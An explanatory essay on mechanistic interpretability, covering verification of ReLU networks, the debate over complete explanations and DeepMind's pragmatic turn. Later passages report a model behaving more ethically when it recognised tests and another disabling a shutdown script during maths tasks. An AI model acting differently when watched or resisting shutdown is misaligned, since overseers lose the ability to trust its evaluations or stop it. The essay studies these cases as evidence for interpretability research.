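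The solver's task is difficult because it may have to consider both the on and off states of each ReLU neuron. A network with 14 layers of 50 such neurons has 700 neurons and up to $2^{700}$ combinations of states. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the work by fixing some neurons in the state they have on the chosen input. They add this restriction to the formula, which keeps the guarantee valid.

The tests used networks with 1 to 14 layers of 50 neurons on images with up to 3,072 input values, and smaller networks on medical data. An earlier version of the method, which fixes no neurons, always ran out of time once networks had four layers. The new version handles much deeper networks within a limit of 10 to 15 minutes per image. Some cases still time out, and more do with 200 neurons per layer. For comparison, Choi and colleagues described 458,752 neurons in one Llama model.

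These formulas can take up megabytes, so people need other software to visualise them. Each formula covers only some inputs, and the answer it guarantees for those inputs can be wrong. A proof that small changes in the measurements can't alter the answer could still be valuable for a small network in a medical device.

### Is a complete explanation a realistic goal?

The case for aiming at a complete explanation starts from the fact that a network's parameters are a finite description of everything it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argues that people can't understand a program by examining its behaviour on every possible input, because there are too many inputs, but they can read its code. Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its neurons or features to variables, and notes that engineers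 have often understood programs as large as operating systems.

On this view, low formula scores may mean that researchers have divided the activations into the wrong parts. This fits recent findings that features are easier to describe than neurons, that larger dictionaries reduce the linear error, and that removing one dominant direction improves the reconstructions. The nonlinear error is the main reason to doubt that larger dictionaries would remove the remaining error, although a different kind of dictionary might do better.

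Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that explaining AI models mechanistically is a mistaken goal. They compare the models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also argue that if a paragraph could capture a large model's behaviour, nobody would have needed a model whose weights take up terabytes.

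This is a strong argument against short explanations of whole models, but Olah doesn't expect short explanations either. He expects explaining a model to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program. A long explanation would avoid the objection about length if people could consult and understand one part at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the parts can be understood separately, partly because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

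Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and a summary leaves those cases out. Many safety risks arise in these cases, even though they barely affect an average, as the 1-in-100,000 example shows.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model's behaviour. This can work without a full explanation, but it also leaves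 part of the model unexplained, since finding a pattern for honesty doesn't show that nothing else makes the model deceive.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with specific tasks. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

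The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shaped this view. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve them but found the reconstruction error hard to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent but seems unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for a given purpose. Tests on specific tasks were more useful. The team had expected simple classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

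The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved most ethically when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that tracks this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

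The audit supports the claim that the model had information about being tested and that this information affected its behaviour. That was enough to show the 0% rate was misleading. The audit doesn't show that the true rate is 8%, because the subtraction removed only part of the effect and may have changed other things. It also doesn't rule out other ways the model could recognise a test.

Some tasks don't require looking inside the model. The DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why it sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour in this setting, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for resisting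 shutdown elsewhere.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post replying to the team, argues that judging methods this way will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take extra work and have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model. Those that survive may be good at improving a score without showing how the model works. The team partly anticipated this objection in its essay. They say that some tasks, such as finding a hidden goal, can test understanding directly, and they accept that some researchers should keep doing basic research without a specific task in mind.

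The pragmatic position is convincing for presence claims and for changes that researchers can test, because a partial explanation can be correct and useful even when much of the model is unexplained. It is weaker when a decision depends on an absence claim, such as "this model has no hidden goal". A developer could then report how often the search behind that claim finds deliberately planted goals, and add safeguards that would still work if the search had missed a hidden goal.
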